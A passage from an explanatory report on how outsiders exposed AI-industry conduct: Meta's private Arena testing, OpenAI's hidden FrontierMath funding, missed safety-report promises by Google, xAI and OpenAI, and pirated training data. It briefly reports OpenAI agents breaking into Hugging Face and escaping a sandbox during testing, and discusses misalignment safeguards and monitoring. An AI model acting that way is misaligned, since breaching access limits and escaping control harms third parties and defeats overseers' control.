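LeCun's position also makes his account weaker evidence. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach, and he was openly critical of Meta's new AI leadership. He may have known about Llama 4 from colleagues, but he was not speaking for Meta, so his statement is not an admission by the company. The test-set claim remains an allegation and may have been a false alarm. It probably seemed more credible because the leaderboard story, which broke the same weekend, was true.

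### How many versions did Meta try?

Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues published a much larger investigation of the leaderboard. Most worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models are ranked on Arena, and they disclosed this interest. The others worked at universities and a nonprofit institute. In November 2024, Cohere had asked the organisers why one of its models seemed to appear in so few battles. During those discussions, it learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

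*The Leaderboard Illusion* drew on several sources covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private entries, the researchers collected about 5,800 random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks had another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. The models' answers could be wrong, as with Grok's accounts of its own prompt. But LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which disputed many of the paper's claims, did not challenge the count for Meta.

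The concern was that a developer who entered 27 versions and published only the best result would tend to pick one that had been lucky. When a developer enters one model and publishes the result, luck is as likely to lower the rating as to raise it. Bradley-Terry ratings depend on the results being a fair sample, and selecting a score because it is high violates that assumption.

Singh and colleagues also tried this. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter Cohere model twice under different names, without telling LMArena. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

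LMArena and the investigators disagreed about what most of the findings meant:

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from publishing only the best version | In simulation, about 100 points with 10 versions (summary) or 50 points with 20 (main text) | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then shrinking to zero |
| One model entered twice | A gain is possible even without a better model | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
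| Who could test privately | A few favoured developers | Any developer, subject to capacity |
| Open models' share | 29.7 percent of data for open-weight models, 8.9 percent for fully open-source ones | 40.9 percent for open models of all kinds |
| Effect of training on Arena data | Wins on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it says little about Arena |

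The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena criticised the paper's figure of 8.8 percent for leaving out open-weight models such as Llama, but the paper counts those separately. Its two shares add up to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's 40.9 percent.

The dispute over the gain from private testing matters more. If the ratings of a developer's versions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 10 versions will be about $1.54\sigma$ above the average, and the best of 20 about $1.87\sigma$. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions then requires a $\sigma$ of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 requires only about 27, so the paper's two figures can't describe the same simulation. LMArena was also right that the size of the gain depends on $\sigma$, which it said the investigators had chosen arbitrarily.

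LMArena's own figure of 11 points is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. New votes after the release would gradually remove this advantage.

However, if Arena's voters really do prefer one version, it will stay ahead as new votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit, because its tests help developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues object that a rival with a single entry can't choose among versions, so a developer with weaker models overall can rank higher. Another reason for doubt is that the version of Maverick that did so well with voters was not the one Meta released to the public.

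### Did LMArena have a secret policy?

The paper called private testing an unstated policy. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. In April 2024 an unexplained model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Arena, and about a week later an error message revealed that it came from OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”*, noted at the time that the organisers documented their use of anonymous names for such tests, which supports LMArena's reply. The public could therefore have known that private testing took place, but few people seem to have known how many versions a developer could enter. LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that every developer may test several.

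LMArena also said that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick had ranked second and nobody could download it. Perhaps this was the mismatch between Meta's interpretation and LMArena's expectations, but LMArena had let the entry onto its leaderboard. When the organisers first responded to the paper on X, they said that they published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed because this did not address his main worry, that a company could test dozens of models, release the one with the highest score and leave the others' scores unpublished.

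The researchers asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on private entries, for example three at a time. LMArena announced smaller changes. It would clearly mark retired models, after the paper had found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles while the official list named only 47. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but a developer could still keep its unsuccessful versions secret. LMArena had already said after the Maverick case that it was updating its policies to reinforce "fair, reproducible evaluations".

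### Who paid for FrontierMath?

Outsiders could audit Arena because it publishes much of its voting data. Other benchmarks have to keep their questions secret so that models cannot learn the answers in advance, which means the public has to trust whoever holds the questions. A case from a few months before Llama 4 shows how this can go wrong.

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, introduced a benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written new, unpublished problems for it, and the leading models solved at most 2 percent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 percent. That day Epoch posted the fifth version of its paper on the benchmark, with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with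 o3* recounts that the first four versions had not mentioned OpenAI.

The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems. This became public in January 2025 through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its writer was an Epoch contractor, according to Fortune (2025). The post drew on different versions of the paper, which anyone could compare. It also reported that the project's mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential without being told who was paying, which only people close to the project knew. The writer acknowledged having only second-hand information that OpenAI had the problems and answers.

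Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed it in a reply to the post. He wrote that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this or the source of the funding until around o3's launch. He apologised and said Epoch should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. He also said OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the material.

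Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch. The contract also appears less restrictive than Besiroglu's apology had suggested, since it allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch told only some of them. OpenAI's terms required the secrecy towards the public, but Epoch was at fault for much of the secrecy towards contributors.

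In January 2025, o3's 25.2 percent score was supported only by OpenAI's own claim, and Epoch's early answers were also unclear about how outsiders could check it. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had no access to a separate "holdout" set, which let Epoch verify results independently. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing this set. He personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The clarification also described the set as unfinished and said that OpenAI would receive its 50 problems but not their solutions.

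OpenAI's account comes mainly through Epoch. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI fully supported the holdout set, and its employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", which he said matched Epoch's understanding. Several commenters on LessWrong doubted that a promise not to train on the problems was enough. A developer that has the answers can test many experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the problems at all. Another commenter asked what the harm was, since OpenAI had plenty of other hard problems to train on. Others replied that a good test is scarcer than training material, and that some mathematicians might have refused to take part had they known.

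There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems or misreported its score. But the public had good reason to think FrontierMath was independent of the companies whose models it tested, and OpenAI's terms kept Epoch from correcting that impression. The funding stayed hidden for three to seven weeks after the November announcement, depending on the exact day, and OpenAI's data access for less than 12 weeks. Epoch's admission came within days at most, since Fortune was already reporting the apology on 21 January. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they agreed to take part.

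## How did outsiders find safety promises that were not kept?

Outsiders exposed the Llama 4 rating by comparing Meta's announcement with the model people could download. They have checked safety promises similarly, by comparing what a company said it would do with what it later published. For each promise, they record the exact wording, date and deadline, then look for a document that would show whether the company kept it.

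By 2024, AI companies had made many safety promises that outsiders could check. That May, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government announced at the time that companies without a published safety framework, a document on how they would measure the risks of their models, would publish one before the next summit. That summit opened in Paris in February 2025, and anyone could see whether a company's framework was missing by then.

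Other promises made the same day are much harder to check. Companies promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to be transparent with the public unless this increased risk or revealed sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", as quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Each company weighs the harm and benefit for itself, so an outsider who finds nothing published cannot tell whether the company broke the promise or used the exception.

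Outsiders cannot check even a precise promise themselves if keeping it leaves no public trace. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's testing institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies' websites could not have shown this, because a government test becomes public only if somebody mentions it.

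### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to everyone for free. It labelled the release "experimental" and published no model card. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, later published *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which lists the company's promises alongside a dated record of its actions.

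| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model without safety information |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini tells TechCrunch that there is no model card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model internally, but does not answer whether the UK AI Security Institute was involved |
| 16 April | Google publishes a model card, which doesn't mention external testing |
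| 28 April | Google adds a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them |
| 29 August | Google's reply to UK lawmakers names the institute as a tester |

The card came 22 days after the release and 13 days after TechCrunch's report. PauseAI rounds this up to "almost a month".

Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics said the missing card broke promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. After the card appeared, Fortune reported that a Google spokesperson had called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Whether the spokesperson was right depends on the promise.

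The first Seoul commitment was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so, and there is no public evidence that it hadn't. The commitment doesn't set a date for publishing the results, which is presumably why PauseAI accuses Google of violating only its "spirit". At the White House in 2023, Google and other companies had also promised to publish reports on all significant new models. That promise didn't set a date either, so the charge of lateness relies on what the promises were for. A report that arrives three weeks late is of little use to people who have been using the model in the meantime, and calling the model "experimental" did nothing to protect them.

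PauseAI has a stronger case under the eighth Seoul commitment, in which companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outside actors such as governments took part in assessing their models. Google could have kept this promise in one sentence, even if only to say that no government had been involved. But it did not answer when a reporter asked, and PauseAI found no answer in any technical report Google published up to June.

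Google replied in late August, after 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing it of a "failure to honour" its commitments and asking for a specific timeline for future safety reports. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that its models underwent rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute. It also acknowledged that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March. The public was already using the model by then, which is hard to reconcile with Google's description of the checks as part of development. In its statement to Fortune (2025) on 29 August, 142 days after Fortune had asked its question in April, Google again did not admit a breach.

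A document can also meet the terms of a promise while giving readers very little information. The April card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, criticised its information on safety tests as "meager". Outsiders can easily establish that a report is missing, but it is harder to prove that one is inadequate because the promises hardly specified what a report should contain.

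### Grok 4 and a missed deadline

xAI had also agreed to the Seoul commitments. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that a revised version would follow within three months, which meant by 10 May. No revised version appeared. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' commitments, noticed, and TechCrunch reported the missed deadline on 13 May.

Two months later, on 9 July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Within about a week, critics pointed this out, including Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI, a direct competitor. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published any results. xAI's model card for Grok 4 and its revised framework are both dated 20 August 2025, 42 days after Grok 4's release and 102 days after the deadline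 for the framework.

The missing card drew much more attention than the late framework, although it was less clearly a broken promise. xAI had not made the White House promises in 2023, and at Seoul it had agreed only to general transparency, with a broad exception. For the framework, xAI had set its own deadline. Barak and other critics mainly appealed to what had become normal practice among developers. A company can depart from normal practice without breaking a promise, so the missing card is borderline misconduct by the definition used for these cases.

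### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

Since 1 January 2026, Senate Bill 53 has made some of these promises legal duties. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified model, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. The report must cover the model's capabilities, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk. They may change the safety framework that the act requires them to follow, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

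The Midas Project soon accused OpenAI of breaking this law. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level, and treated it as high because it could not rule this out.

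Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rating triggers several safeguards. The disputed clause requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and internal deployment means use by the company's own staff and systems. Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported the watchdog's argument in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The watchdog argued that OpenAI had given the model the rating that triggers the clause but did not appear to have put the safeguards in place, and had therefore departed from its own framework, which SB 53 obliged it to follow.

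OpenAI answered that the clause applies only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would clarify it in future versions.

A table in the framework lists risks in one column and the safeguards they require in another. In the risks column, OpenAI warned that a model with strong hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get around the company's controls, but the safeguards column doesn't make long-range autonomy a condition. The critics' reading follows the wording of the clause, though OpenAI's fits its purpose. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous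 to him.

Another clause in the framework is less clear than either side's position suggests. Under the heading of long-range autonomy, it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model rates high in any tracked area. This could apply to every such model or only to those with long-range autonomy. OpenAI had been treating models as high in biology since ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so the broader reading would have covered releases well before GPT-5.3-Codex. That makes it more believable that OpenAI never intended the broader reading, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't clarify the clause earlier.

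The facts about the safeguards are less disputed. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that such monitoring does not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the clause applied, OpenAI had all but conceded that it did not comply.

On OpenAI's own reading, everything then depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgment of its experts. The system card itself contains evidence pointing both ways:

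- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- Irregular, a security company, gave it a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.

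The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The mixed results support the claim that OpenAI lacked proof, but they do not show that the model was autonomous.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. In 2025 it had subpoenaed its accuser, the Midas Project, for the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to its founder, Tyler Johnston, as quoted by The Decoder. The subpoena matters little for the charge, because anyone can check the argument against the clause and the system card.

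### What the state has done

In February 2026 a representative of the California attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, told Nolan that the office could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Johnston told Nolan that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked "so where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). That undermines OpenAI's defence for those models, but it doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

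Johnston also thought that, on a plain reading of the framework, the newer models had reached the "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. He conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One route to that level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack qualified.

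At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also mentioned a formal investigation he had announced earlier into the Hugging Face incident. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

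In its suit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

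The Midas Project's charge over GPT-5.3-Codex is still an allegation more than nine months after the group made it. A ruling on the suit might not resolve it, since a court can find that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance without deciding what the framework required in February.

### Promises that left no public trace

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept this promise because they couldn't see how it divided its computing power among its teams.

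Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". On 21 May, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with it, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of computing power and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman had responded to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it, without confirming or denying the shortfall.

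Even someone with internal records would have struggled to say which day OpenAI broke this promise. The company had until 2027 to provide the computing power, so a small share in the first year could have been a slow start. Disbanding the team made that explanation much weaker, although OpenAI could still have argued that it was spending the promised amount on similar research elsewhere. The first public account came at most 321 days after OpenAI announced the promise, and it relied entirely on people who had seen the team's requests fail.

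The other case involved an internal rule that a joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* published the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the insiders who accused the company of recklessness that month. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, then unreleased.

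Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that some of the tests had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The tests had begun 17 to 29 months earlier, sometime in 2022.

Some users in India noticed that Bing was behaving strangely, but no user could have seen that a committee's approval was missing. Microsoft's reversal also shows that a company's denial can be weak evidence when nobody outside can check it. If Microsoft had kept to its first answer, the public would still have only Kokotajlo's second-hand account and the company's denial.

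### Have trackers and reporting laws shortened the lags?

| Case | Detection lag | Admission lag | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: no model card | 9 days | Same day | 13 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: role of governments | 15 days | 142 days | 142 days |
| xAI: revised framework | 3 days | None known | 99 days |
| Grok 4: no system card | About a week | None known | About 5 weeks |
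| GPT-5.3-Codex: missing safeguards (alleged breach) | At most 5 days from release | Same day for the facts, breach disputed | None known |
| Superalignment: computing power | At most 321 days | None known | None, team disbanded |
| Bing test in India | 17 to 29 months | Unclear, after a denial | None, test already over |

Anyone who looks for a document can discover within days that it is missing, and people were doing this well before SB 53 took effect. The figure for GPT-5.3-Codex is less certain than it looks, because the disputed clause concerns internal use, which may have begun before the public release. OpenAI has not said when internal use began.

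Trackers have probably helped most with promises that few people were watching. The Midas Project was tracking xAI's 10 May deadline, which few reporters would have been following. Trackers can also record when a company rewrites a promise to avoid having to keep it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But grades published twice a year don't give a fast warning, and trackers have to rely on what companies publish.

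Google could argue in 2025 that no promise gave a date for its model card. SB 53 removes that excuse by requiring the report by the time of deployment, so a missing report can be a violation on the first day. However, the act's definition of deployment excludes releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company could try to claim that exception for a release it calls "experimental".

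It is hard to tell from so few cases whether this has changed behaviour. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.3-Codex on the day of the release, but it had published cards for many models when no law required them. The Midas Project was able to make its charge within days because the card contained both the rating and OpenAI's remarks about its own safeguards. A law can shorten the time before a correction only if someone enforces it or the company expects that someone will.

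SB 53 does much less to expose conduct inside a company. Large developers must regularly send their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the same office, and KQED found that even the July break-in fell outside the duty to report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the act. The act also protects whistleblowers, which may matter more for cases like Superalignment and the Bing test, because only people inside the companies could have revealed them. The act would not clearly have required a public report in either case, because it contains no general duty to publish how much computing power a safety team receives or whether an internal board approved a test.

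## How did the use of pirated books and online video as training data come to light?

AI developers rarely publish their training data, and a chatbot's answers seldom reveal which books or videos it was trained on. Yet since 2023 the public has learned that Meta and Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and newspapers have reported that OpenAI transcribed YouTube videos on a huge scale. The evidence came from a reporter who examined a public dataset, from anonymous employees and, above all, from lawsuits.

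### Books3

In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed a dataset called Books3 among its training sources. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, had made Books3 by converting a pirate collection of e-books to plain text. He had announced this openly, but few readers of the paper knew what the dataset contained. Alex Reisner, a writer and programmer, worked out which books were in it and published his findings that August in *Revealed* (2023), an article in The Atlantic.

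Reisner found Books3 inside the Pile, a much larger collection of training text compiled by the AI research group EleutherAI. The file was too big for a text editor, so he wrote a program to extract every line labeled "Books3". Each line held the full text of a book, but no title or author. A second program searched the text for ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books, and a third looked these up in an online database. He identified more than 170,000 of about 190,000 entries, including novels by Stephen King and Zadie Smith. The remaining 20,000 or so had no ISBN or were missing from the database. Some entries were reissues, so the number of different books was probably a little lower. In September, The Atlantic added a search tool in *These 183,000 Books Are Fueling the Biggest Fight in Publishing and Tech* that let authors look for their own names.

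Reisner connected the dataset to companies mostly through their own papers. Meta and the financial data company Bloomberg had both named Books3 when they announced their models. Bloomberg confirmed this to him and said it would leave Books3 out of future versions. EleutherAI did not dispute that it had also used the dataset. Meta declined to comment, but by January 2024 it had admitted using Books3, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can’t Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta’s Seeding Defense*.

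Anyone with a copy of the Pile could repeat Reisner's analysis, so it is strong evidence of what Meta's model was trained on. It couldn't show what Meta's managers knew about the books' origin. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, told Reisner that what they knew could matter in court, because an unauthorised source would probably count for less if a company didn't know where the books came from.

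The method also worked only for developers that had named the dataset, so Meta's early openness made it an easier target. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 in early 2021, as a judge later found, but Reisner's article did not mention the company. OpenAI had described part of GPT-3's training data in 2020 as two "internet-based books corpora", called Books1 and Books2, and nobody outside the company knew what was in Books2. Meta's paper on Llama 2, released in July 2023, named neither Books3 nor the Pile, so the method could not be used on that model.

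### A million hours of YouTube

In April 2024 the *New York Times* reported on training data that no company had disclosed. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz, Kang and colleagues, 2024) says that OpenAI ran out of good English text in late 2021 and built a speech recognition tool, Whisper, to produce more text from YouTube videos and podcasts. A team then transcribed over one million hours of YouTube video, and OpenAI used the transcripts to train GPT-4.

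The reporters relied on anonymous sources. Eight described the shortage of text, and six described the purpose of Whisper. Three people who knew of internal conversations gave the figure of a million hours and said that employees had discussed whether the plan broke YouTube's rules. Two said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had personally helped to collect the videos. The article cites no documents for these claims. The account is more believable because several people agreed, although some of them may have heard the figure from the same colleague. The *Times* also acknowledged in the report that it was suing OpenAI over the use of its own articles.

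YouTube's rules forbid using its videos in "independent" applications and collecting them by automated means. The sources said OpenAI employees knew they were in a legal grey area but believed copyright law allowed the training. OpenAI told the reporters only that it used "numerous sources" of data. It neither confirmed nor denied the transcription, so it remains an allegation.

Creators had no practical way to find out about the copying, but Google, which owns YouTube, was better placed to notice it than anyone else outside OpenAI. Two people said that some Google employees knew, and that the company took no action because it had trained its own models on YouTube transcripts and feared a public outcry. Matt Bryant, a Google spokesman, said the company had no knowledge of OpenAI's practices. Google also said that its agreements with YouTube creators allowed it to use some videos.

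The same article had better evidence about Meta, because an employee had shared recordings of internal meetings. In March and April 2023, Meta's managers, lawyers and engineers met almost daily about the company's lack of data. They discussed paying $10 a book for rights, buying the publisher Simon & Schuster, and collecting copyrighted work from the internet even if authors sued. One manager argued that Meta could follow OpenAI's "market precedent". When a lawyer raised "ethical" concerns, nobody responded. The recordings showed Meta weighing its options, but not what it then downloaded.

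Strike 3 Holdings, which makes adult films, monitors BitTorrent for copies of them. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system whose users exchange pieces of files directly and can see each other's internet addresses. According to Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk*, Strike 3 alleges that 47 addresses on Meta's corporate network downloaded nearly 2,400 of its films between 2018 and 2025, and that Meta wanted them to train video models. Meta replied that so few downloads over seven years looked more like private use by employees or visitors. A judge let Strike 3's lawsuit go ahead in June 2026. An internet address can identify the network used for a download, but it is weak evidence of the purpose. Strike 3 also cites download patterns that it says look automated, but proving its claim about training would probably take Meta's internal records.

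### Suchir Balaji's argument

On 23 October 2024 Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly accused the company of using copyrighted work unlawfully. US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Balaji (2024) argued in *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* that none of these four factors seemed to favour ChatGPT.

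His most straightforward argument was about the market. ChatGPT answers questions that people used to take to other websites, and he cited a study that found traffic to Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, fell by about 12 percent after ChatGPT's release. He added that OpenAI was already paying some publishers for their data, so training without a license deprived others of income.

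For the amount taken, he tried to measure how much of ChatGPT's output came from its training data, even when it copied no sentence exactly. Let $X$ be the training data and $Y$ the model's output. Entropy, written $H$, measures in bits how unpredictable a text is. The information that the output shares with the training data is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the unpredictability that remains once the training data are fixed, or roughly how much a finished model's answers vary. Balaji divided this by $H(X)$ to get a share. Nobody can calculate $H(Y)$ directly, because that would mean training the model on every possible dataset. If one assumes that it is at least as large as $H(X)$, then

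$$\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(X)} \ge 1 - \frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(X)}$$

The more predictable a model's answers are, the larger the share that must come from its training data. Balaji estimated that share at 73 to 94 percent for a few sample answers from ChatGPT.

These percentages are uncertain. Balaji assumed that ordinary English has about 0.95 bits of unpredictability per character, so a share of 73 percent means that the answer had about 0.26 bits per character. But the estimates he cited for English range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits, which would put the same answer anywhere from 57 to 80 percent. An answer can also be predictable because a question has only one correct reply, and copyright doesn't protect facts. Balaji called the analysis rough and conceded that the training that makes ChatGPT more predictable could have inflated the result.

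Balaji's essay contained no new facts about what OpenAI had copied. He wrote that ChatGPT's training data were not publicly known, and he relied on published studies and answers that any user could have obtained. In an interview quoted in *Fair Use* (2024), he said that a system like GPT-4 makes a complete copy of the data it learns from, but this describes the technology in general. His disclosure drew attention because he had worked at OpenAI, and it should count as an informed opinion on the law. OpenAI argued that training on copyrighted material is fair use because it transforms the works for a different purpose. Balaji died in November 2024, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

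### What Meta's internal messages showed

In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents, many of which stay sealed unless a judge orders their release. The writers Sarah Silverman, Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta in July 2023, a month before Reisner's article. Eighteen months later, their case produced the first internal records of Meta's use of Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library with tens of millions of books.

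The authors' lawyers quoted a Meta memo that described LibGen as "a dataset we know to be pirated". Locus (2025) reported that the AI team had approval to use it after an "escalation to MZ", meaning Mark Zuckerberg. The memo also warned that press coverage could weaken Meta's negotiating position. According to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025), published on 9 January, the lawyers also alleged that an employee had admitted removing copyright information from the books to conceal the infringement.

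Meta had tried to keep some of this secret. In February 2025, lawyers for the writers suing Meta reminded the court that the judge had already quoted the memo as evidence that Meta wanted documents sealed "to avoid negative publicity" (*Kadrey letter re crime fraud exception Feb 13 2025*, 2025). According to the filing quoted in *Torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right* (2025), emails unsealed that month showed that Meta had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes of data, including at least 35.7 from LibGen and a similar site. The title quotes one employee's message. Another employee had recommended that colleagues "do not externally cite the use of any training data including LibGen".

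These messages are evidence of what people at Meta knew, which Reisner's dataset could not provide. They are also much stronger evidence of concealment than the missing names in the Llama 2 paper, which Meta could have explained as ordinary commercial secrecy. However, the lawyers chose the quotations, and one employee's recommendation does not establish company policy. Meta admitted in January 2025 that it had downloaded LibGen, and it defended the download as fair use.

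It is less clear when Meta began using LibGen. The lawyers' letter refers to a decision of 7 April 2023, the same period as the meetings in the *Times*'s recordings. If the use began then, it stayed hidden for about 21 months.

A similar lawsuit revealed that OpenAI had also used LibGen. The company responded in March 2025 that it had not used those datasets to develop the models then behind ChatGPT. It said that employees who had since left had created the datasets, and that it had last used them in 2021, more than three years before the public learned of their use.

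### Anthropic's library

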